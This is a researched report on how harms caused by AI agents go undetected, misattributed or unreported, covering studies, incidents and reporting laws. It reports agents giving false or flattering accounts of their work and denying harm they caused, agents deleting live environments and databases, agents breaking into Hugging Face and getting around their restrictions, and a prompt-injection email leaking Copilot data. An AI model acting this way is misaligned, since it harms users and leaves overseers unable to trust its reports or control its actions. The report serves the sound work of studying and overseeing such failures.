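The low rates on the airline tasks in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* reflect how the benchmark marks success. It compares the final database with the one that a correct run should produce, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task, which exposes the breach. But the paper also cites runs by another model, without added safeguards, in which 17 of 98 passing airline runs broke a policy rule. On AgentDojo, 26 of the 71 successful runs with a violation involved a user who had asked for the prohibited action and so would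 probably not complain.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, gives a lower rate than most of these. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials of tasks with at least one prohibition. The other 8.8% includes trials in which the agent also failed the task, so the share of silent breaches would be smaller. Most failures on these tasks came from work the agents left undone, which a customer would be more likely to notice.

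When researchers counted only breaches of specific policy rules, between 0.7% and 17% of successful runs contained one. At those rates, a company handling thousands of requests a day could accumulate many breaches without receiving a complaint. However, these figures come from tests, which do not establish how often a breach would have hurt anyone.

### The agent's own report

People who hand a task to an agent often learn what it did from the agent's own report, so a false report can hide any of these harms. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It calls a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict or do not support it.

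To measure how common unfaithful claims are in agents' reports, the researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one complete report from each where they could. They removed reports that were outside the study's scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test to support it.

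The researchers used a different set of reports to work out what types of false claim agents make. They began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. From these they kept claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected, and they were able to classify 339. Some of the claims fell into more than one type:

- 235 (69%) overstated what the work had achieved, for example by announcing that a task was complete when part of it was missing.
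- 45 (13%) misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check.
- 42 (12%) gave an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule as fact.
- 28 (8%) credited real work to the wrong source, feature or version.

The agents had usually done some real work, which made their reports convincing. One agent reported that a corrected service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it tested the previous version, which was still running. In another session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. The user found out because the original request still showed conflicts.

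That user had a signal that something was wrong, as did every user in the classification. The classification could not include false claims that nobody questioned, so its percentages for each type have the same visibility problem as incident reports and probably under-represent errors that produce no later symptom. The 37% figure does not have this problem, because the researchers sampled those reports without regard to whether anyone had complained.

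Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that silent failures are common in real work. However, it measures false claims, many of which do little damage. For example, one agent reported 14 outstanding to-do items when there were 10. When users challenged a claim, resolving it took a median of three further messages from them and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Developers can also run the code they receive, whereas people who ask an agent to summarise a contract or answer customers have no equivalent test. A false report could therefore affect them more, but the study does not cover them.

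The records often contain enough information for a reader to catch a false claim. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the preceding records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. When they also gave it their classification as a guide, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Knowing what to look for therefore helps a reader catch many more false claims, but few users read the records at all.

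Submitted work is also a poor sign that an agent has succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

### Failures that somebody found late

Wang and colleagues place 152 of the 695 incidents (22%) in the category "failure goes undetected", which covers errors that nobody notices in time. Somebody eventually detected all 152. In one, Deloitte had prepared a report for an Australian government department at a cost of A$440,000, and an academic found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in it after it was already public.

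The category shows that people sometimes find errors late, and that outsiders sometimes find them. But the collection could contain the same 152 incidents whether people eventually found half of all such errors or one in ten thousand.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how much each agent did without its user. In 114 of the 152 incidents the user was involved at every step, and in 38 the agent worked on its own between points of contact. Among failures that were visible but too fast to stop, the category that includes PocketOS, the user was involved at every step in 6 and the agent worked on its own in 54. Agents working alone may tend to fail visibly, but the same pattern would appear if their quiet failures went unnoticed because nobody was watching. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

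### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms develop gradually, with no single event that anyone could notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers AI systems of all kinds, and many of its 1,331 incidents involving children concern chatbots or image generators rather than agents. Its authors judge that gradual harms are under-reported, including in their own counts. Sexualisation is the most common type of direct harm in the collection, largely because of fake images. It accounts for 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. The authors caution that this ranking reflects what reaches the public, and does not show that sexualisation outweighs growing dependence on a chatbot.

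One of their worked examples shows how a slow harm can enter the record. A 14-year-old boy became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. The researchers classify the harm by its reported outcome, as loss of life, and record the dependence as the failure that led to it. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to cross a safety threshold, so checking each message could miss the danger. Another child could become just as dependent without a death or a lawsuit, and the family might never think of it as an incident.

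The codebook also lists desensitisation as a psychological harm, but none of the 1,331 incidents falls under it. This is only weak evidence that the harm is rare, because when a child gradually becomes harder to shock, there is no single event for parents to report or journalists to cover.

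## Tracing a harm to an agent

Suppose an accounts clerk finds in April that the company has been paying a supplier late since January, because somebody changed the payment terms in the supplier's record. The record's history shows a colleague's name beside the change. That colleague uses an agent to tidy up supplier records, and the agent works through the colleague's account. Two other employees and a nightly import have edited the record since. The colleague can't remember that day, and the log of the agent's session has expired. The clerk corrects the terms and attributes the mistake to a typing error.

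Somebody noticed this harm, but no collection of agent incidents will include it. The clerk could also be right, since people do mistype payment terms, and the company's remaining records would not settle the question.

### Shared accounts and expired logs

Many agents work through the accounts of the people who use them. Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Unless the software labels an agent's changes separately, they appear under that person's name. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (ROGUE-AI; Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts, so anyone who judged by the account name would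 have blamed the employees.

Delay makes tracing harder because logs expire. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a company checks its records every 90 days and errors occur evenly over that time, 30-day logs will still exist for only a third of the errors it finds. A company can keep its own logs for longer, but it has to decide to do so before it knows anything is wrong.

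The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. In simulated tasks, Wang, Alam and colleagues compared what agents said at the end of a session with what had happened to the files, accounts and messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions and omitted or denied it in 77 of them (57%). GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 49 sessions and omitted or denied it in 18 (37%).

### What an investigator would need

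Even with a full log, an incident can have more than one correct causal explanation. Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

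Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the developer fails to filter the input, and an agent follows the instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Either filtering the input better or blocking the website might have prevented the leak, but different people would have to do each.

Ezell and colleagues also list records that would help an investigator tell such causes apart. The table applies the main ones to the supplier's payment terms.

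| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the colleague asked the agent to change the terms |
| Documents the agent read | Whether an old contract contained the wrong terms |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whether the agent confused two suppliers |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent edited the record at all, and what it replaced |
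| The developer's standing instructions, the model version and its settings | Whether the agent had a rule against such edits, and how to rerun the session |

These records can still leave gaps. An agent's written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision. A browser agent's log may consist of screen snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

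Public reports contain almost none of the evidence needed to trace a harm to an agent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on news articles, while the developers and the companies that run the agents hold the logs. Logs can contain personal data and business secrets. Ezell and colleagues add that companies have no secure system for sharing them and are unsure what liability sharing would create. They recommend that public reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, and that developers keep fuller records for investigators who ask.

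Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, to show how much information is missing from public advisories. Security researchers had studied the flaw closely, and Microsoft had fixed it. From the advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the outgoing data. They could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. This matters to developers because the two faults may need different fixes.

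### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Changes like these normally need a second person's approval, but these did not. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

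Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

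Amazon and the Financial Times' sources agree that an AI tool was involved and that engineers gave it too much freedom, but they disagree about which cause to name. The service would probably have stayed up if the permissions had been narrower or the tool had not decided to delete the environment. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were dangerous whoever held them, but not that an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment. To test that, an outsider would need to know how often engineers and agents make such choices, and would also want Amazon's review of the outage, which is internal.

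OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, notes Amazon's denial but classifies the event as an AI malfunction. It also attributes the outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the December changes and that the earlier outage involved Q Developer. A researcher relying on this summary would record a clear agent failure, while one relying on Amazon's account would record an access-control error. ROGUE-AI's attempt to recreate the deletion in a simulated cloud system did not settle the matter, because the published accounts contain little about what led the agent to run the command.

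### Blaming an agent by mistake

Reports can also blame an agent for something that people did. In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for wiping a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The show's broadcaster, TV4, denied this, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. The season needed a complete re-edit, which delayed the premiere until 2027, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*.

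ROGUE-AI gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, an AI system looked for the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account, a security advisory or a post by the victim. A person decided the cases in which no AI system could confirm a source. The results were:

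- 168 incidents (66%) stood as recorded.
- 76 (30%) needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model.
- 2 (1%) conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish case.
- 7 (3%) remained unconfirmed.

Reports that blame an agent are rarely wrong about the basic event. Corrections to the model's name still matter to anyone who counts incidents by model, because a wrong name attributes one developer's failure to another.

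The check is weaker evidence about blame. The most detailed source often comes from somebody with a stake in the answer, as in the Kiro case, where the fullest first-hand account is Amazon's. All 253 reports also described an agent failure, so the check could find agents that reporters had wrongly blamed, but not agents that companies had wrongly cleared. Finding wrongly cleared agents would require starting from events that companies had attributed to human error and looking for an agent in the logs.

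### Shared causes and missing categories

In most well-known agent incidents, too, the agent was only one of several causes. According to Tom's Hardware, PocketOS's founder blamed the loss of the database more on the design of Railway's cloud service, which let a program delete a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, than on the agent. The OECD monitor nevertheless attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

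*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data in a similar way. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and Claude Code erased the live one instead of duplicates. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Yet ROGUE-AI classifies the case as "wrong target", which covers agents acting on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount.

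That label follows from a rule Wang, Alam and colleagues use: when a report gives several causes, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Different people need some such rule to sort the same reports in the same way, and this one suits a study of agents' decisions. But it drops the laptop, the missing checks and the cloud provider's design from the categories, leaving a clear type of failure in which an agent destroys the wrong thing.

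Harms are harder to trace to an agent when no single destructive act caused them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity failures in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, which Amazon counts as user error, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

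Amazon's position is defensible, since the engineer made the change. A collection of agent incidents might also leave the event out, because the tool only gave advice. But if employees often act on bad advice from agents, each event will be recorded as the employee's mistake, and nobody will define a category for the pattern. The clerk would likewise record the wrong payment terms for the supplier as a typing error, if at all. Companies would then see more human errors or software faults after introducing agents, but their records would not connect the increase to the agents.

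Missing detail can also merge categories that should be separate. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the system misidentified a stop sign. Someone working from brief reports could file both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, even though engineers would have to fix different things.

### Leaving out doubtful cases

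Researchers could reply that a collection should contain only harms that an agent clearly caused. If they include events like the Swedish deletion, developers may spend time preventing failures that never happened, and companies will have an excuse to dismiss the other reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues also needed a definite cause for each incident because they wanted to rebuild it. They dropped the nine conflicting or unconfirmed reports. Of the remaining 244, they kept only the 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm and which they could reproduce without training a model.

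Deciding whether the agent's choice caused the harm was difficult, however. Two AI models independently labelled the incidents on six points. They agreed least on this one, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and most on who the attacker was, if there was one, at 0.88. A third model settled the disagreements. The judgement used to decide which incidents to include was therefore the least reliable, even among reports that already blamed an agent.

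A strict rule that leaves out doubtful cases skews the categories, because some kinds of harm are harder to trace to an agent than others. A deletion can usually be traced to a command, while a wrong record may have had many editors, so the rule removes far more wrong records than deletions.

Leaving out reports in which an agent's role is uncertain can distort the share of each type of harm more than including them. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypothetical reports. In 60 of them, an agent clearly deleted data. In the other 40, a record is wrong and an agent may have caused the error, and agents actually caused 20 of these errors. Wrong records then make up 20 of the 80 real agent harms, or 25%. The researcher would calculate a share of 0% by leaving out the doubtful reports and 40% by including them all. The 40% estimate is closer, as it would be whenever agents caused more than 15 of the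 40 errors.

The researcher could instead keep the doubtful reports and mark them as doubtful. Readers could then see that the share lies between 0% and 40%, and a developer deciding what to test would at least learn that agents may be corrupting records.

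## Who reports an agent's failure, and why

Even after someone has traced a harm to an agent, the public learns of it only if a person or company that knows about it chooses to report it. That could be the agent's user, the company that deployed it, the developer that built it, a security researcher, or an outsider whom the agent harmed. Each has something different to gain or lose by reporting.

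### What each party gains and risks

Jer Crane had little left to hide when he posted about PocketOS's deleted database, because the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had already found their bookings missing. His post gave them an explanation and made the response of Railway, the hosting company, a public matter. The drawback was that it also revealed that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. Jason Lemkin, who was only trying out Replit's agent, had even less to lose and already had a large audience.

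Most users have no audience for a report of an agent's failure, and many would have to admit in it that they had trusted the agent too much. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents involving AI, found that both users and developers report too little.

A company that catches its own mistake has more reason to keep quiet. Suppose a support agent emails one client's details to another, and an employee spots this in a weekly review before the recipient does. Publishing an account would help other companies avoid the same mistake but would bring the company almost no benefit. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use all of this.

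A rough calculation shows when silence pays. Let D be the cost to the company when a harm becomes public, E the extra cost if the public learns that the company hid it, and p the probability that it will come out anyway. Publishing costs D, while silence costs p(D + E) on average. A company that cared only about these costs would publish when

p > D / (D + E)

If hiding a harm doubles its cost once exposed (E = D), publishing is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If hiding it makes that cost ten times as large (E = 9D), the chance only has to be above 10%. PocketOS's chance of exposure was close to 100%, because its customers' customers were standing at rental counters. For the misdirected email, the chance might be 1% or 2%, which is below both thresholds.

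Managers also weigh contracts, legal duties and their own consciences, so some will disclose failures anyway. But the calculation suggests that companies will most often stay quiet about the harms that outsiders are least likely to notice. Those categories of harm would then be underreported by companies and outsiders alike. Insiders sometimes go to the press, as when four people familiar with Amazon's Kiro outage spoke to the Financial Times.

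Developers face a similar choice, but someone their agent harmed could report the failure first. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two slow disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

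Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more questions than those that cooperate less.

A security researcher has almost the opposite incentives. Publishing a working attack builds the researcher's reputation and sometimes brings in customers, and a demonstration usually has no victim who would prefer silence. The vendor may want a delay while it fixes the flaw, but it can seldom prevent publication permanently. Researchers may also have commercial reasons for choosing a target. Matt Palmer, who found personal data exposed in apps built with Lovable, worked for its competitor Replit. His findings were still accurate, and Lovable had no comparable reason to publish them. These incentives help explain why demonstrations make up so much of the catalogues.

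Outsiders have no product to protect, but may not know an agent was involved. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Until then, officers would have had little reason to treat the tip differently from one sent by a person.

### What companies tell their investors

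Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings could in principle reveal agent failures that they would prefer not to publicise.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether companies name AI incidents in their filings when those incidents are already public. They took 1,389 records dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and looked for a US-listed company that had developed or deployed each system. They dropped 243 incidents that involved private companies, 398 that named no particular organisation, and 441 others, mostly because they could not identify the company with enough confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

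The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific mention they found.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
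| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the seven cases in the first two rows had already become financial or legal problems. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its driverless car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in the first two rows.

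The general language matched both the incident's technology and its harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. An investor might therefore read that chatbots can give wrong answers without learning that the company's chatbot had done so.

The main result held up under several checks. Extending the search to 24 months changed nothing. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents from the bottom two rows and found no missed mentions, although this sample could not rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. Depending on how these disagreements are resolved, five to seven of the 307 incidents had a substantive disclosure.

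The study shows that securities filings would add very little to a collection of incidents, but its 1.3% figure is not a rate for agents because it covers AI systems of all kinds, including recommendation systems and driver assistance. The study looked at only three types of filing, so a company that discussed an incident on its website would still count as not disclosing it. The figure also doesn't show that companies broke the law, since many incidents are too small to matter to investors. And because every incident was already in a public database, the study cannot show how many others companies kept private.

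Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure in a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*. They matched 1,901 incidents from all three general repositories to company filings and found that the companies themselves had reported 33 (1.7%).

The researchers checked whether each company's filings mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, before it happened or in the next report. The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or a security flaw, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The gap also appeared within single companies. Alphabet's filings had already mentioned the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social harms.

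Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms when someone can make them pay. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or sue, while a harm spread across the public seldom gives any one person a claim. The researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, it would also apply to silent harms, because people who do not know that an agent altered their records cannot make a claim.

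### How the Hugging Face intrusion became known

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim was the first to tell the public:

- **10–13 July.** The agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and then broke into its systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion. The company had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible.
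- **19 July.** A security alert at OpenAI drew attention to unusual activity on its own systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- **20 July.** OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to the intrusion.
- **21 July.** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible.
- **28 July.** OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.
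- **26 August.** OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. A Fortune article that day by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

Hugging Face had unusual advantages as a victim. It used AI to sort its security alerts, and its analysis agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. A smaller company might have missed the intrusion or taken it for the work of human criminals. Even Hugging Face could identify only the kind of attacker, and OpenAI had to supply the name.

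OpenAI's alert suggests that it would eventually have found the activity without the announcement of 16 July, but we can't know whether it would have told the public as quickly. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had already published its report and involved the police, so the chance of exposure was high. The four other accounts are a better test of voluntary disclosure because their owners had not complained publicly. OpenAI did disclose them, though during an investigation that the field was watching closely.

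Information can also fail to spread within a company. An OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not yet understand why that mattered.

### What reporting laws require

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the main US law requiring AI developers to report incidents. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Fischer and Presta write that these developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours and define these incidents in essentially the same way.

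Arnold and Llerena explain how high the thresholds are for the definition's four categories. Three require harm that has already happened, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

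The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena note that they may have been searching for any available solution rather than deceiving anyone. The condition about testing arguably held, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because most improvements in a model's abilities could be said to raise that risk. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank.

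SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to a provision quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries may never mention a particular incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers events that directly or indirectly lead to:

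- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition of a serious incident required it to. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

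The Act also has reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. These reports will go to the authorities rather than the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so they would not automatically reach an incident database.

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report agents that break out of their controls. A White House framework for powerful models, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process.

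Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer explains that their central term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but an attack that tricks the agent with hidden instructions does not count. The practices also define near misses and provide channels for reporting them to the agencies.

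### Three ordinary harms under these rules

The table shows whether each of three events at companies that use agents would be reportable under the definitions above. In the first, an agent changes the payment terms in a few supplier records. In the second, an agent emails one client's appointment details to a different client. In the third, an agent deletes a live database, and the company gets the data back some days later.

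| Rules | Silent corruption | Small privacy leak | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models (in force) | No | Arguable | Unlikely |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

None of the events meets the state laws' thresholds for harm, since none injured anyone or came near $1 billion in damage. The events also fall outside the laws' deception category, which covers deception of the frontier developer. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deleted database could not be restored, but that misled a customer, not the developer.

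The privacy leak has the strongest case for being reportable under the EU rules, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. But the duty to report falls on the model's developer, who may never hear about one misdirected email. A company that leaks personal data may have a separate duty to notify a data protection authority, though its notice could describe the email without mentioning an agent. The deleted database would be reportable only if it counted as serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta doubt that even the Hugging Face intrusion met that standard.

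The federal practices cover training and testing, so they exclude events at a customer's business. If the same three events happened during a developer's own tests, the deletion would probably count as a control incident if the agent had crossed a limit, and the leak might count for the same reason. The altered payment terms probably would not, because a mistake on a permitted task does not compromise any control. Even the broadest of these definitions is therefore designed to cover disobedience, not ordinary errors.

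### The argument over thresholds

The practical argument for a high reporting threshold is that officials can read only so many reports. Suppose a developer's agents completed a million jobs a day and made a false claim in 37% of their work reports, the rate Yang and colleagues found in coding sessions. A law that covered every such claim would produce about 370,000 incident reports a day. Most would be trivial, and officials could easily overlook the few that mattered.

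A low reporting threshold can also encourage companies to report everything in vague terms. Allmendinger and colleagues describe cybersecurity research in which companies' risk warnings were at first associated with later breaches. The association weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of their actual exposure. In 2025, the US road-safety regulator chose a higher threshold for reporting crashes involving automated vehicles to filter out minor cases.

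Critics of the current laws reply that a threshold based on mass harm produces reports of events everybody already knows about. Arnold and Llerena add that the deception category requires a developer to determine whether an event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it has to report. Often only an investigation could establish this, and reports are meant to start investigations. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious events and extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

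Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion if the governor had signed it. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

The workload argument is strong against immediate, individual reports of minor events but much weaker against periodic totals. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send anonymised, aggregated reports at intervals and reserve urgent notices for the most severe cases. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed making reports of certain incidents mandatory and reports of others voluntary. American health organisations already report small data breaches as well as large ones, and the reported causes of the small ones are very different.

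Lower reporting thresholds would still miss harms that add up. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that each incident is a single failure by a single system. An agent that makes a small error in each of a thousand records could stay below the threshold each time, even if the combined harm was serious.

Who must report may matter as much as the threshold. A developer usually cannot see what its agent did to a customer's supplier records. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, see even less. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend to companies that deploy AI systems, and that risk criteria should consider an agent's autonomy and tools instead of the computing power used to train it. They also warn that the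 RAISE Act gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend reducing the burden of filing reports.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines faced a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

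The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, but it could also suspend pilots' licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over handling the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, mostly about events that did not end in an accident.

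NASA's analysts read each account and may phone the reporter for more detail. They remove names and other identifying information before an account enters the public database. The reporter gets back a dated strip from the form as proof of filing. If the FAA later discovers an accidental violation, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided the reporter filed within ten days, has had no violation in the past five years, and was not involved in a crime or an accident.

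Companies risk almost nothing by reporting when their reports are confidential, and protection from penalties makes silence the riskier choice. A post on social media or an entry in a public database offers neither benefit. GovAI similarly recommends trying out "safe harbor arrangements" to encourage early and candid reports.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would be harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but only a few companies could have written a report about an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Reporters would also need to notice the failure. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out within minutes, while a clerk who mistakes an agent's wrong payment terms for a typing error would have no reason to report them.

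Protection from penalties also shapes which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude in view of a controller has a stronger reason to file than one whose mistake nobody saw. NASA warns users of the database that reports are voluntary, that it does not verify the events, and that the number of reports on a problem shows only the minimum number of times it occurred. NASA considers the database most valuable for its accounts of how things went wrong.

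## How reports are selected for incident databases

A published account of an agent's failure enters an incident database only after a person or a program finds it and decides that it qualifies. The main repositories do this in different ways, and each way misses some kinds of agent harm more often than others.

### The AI Incident Database

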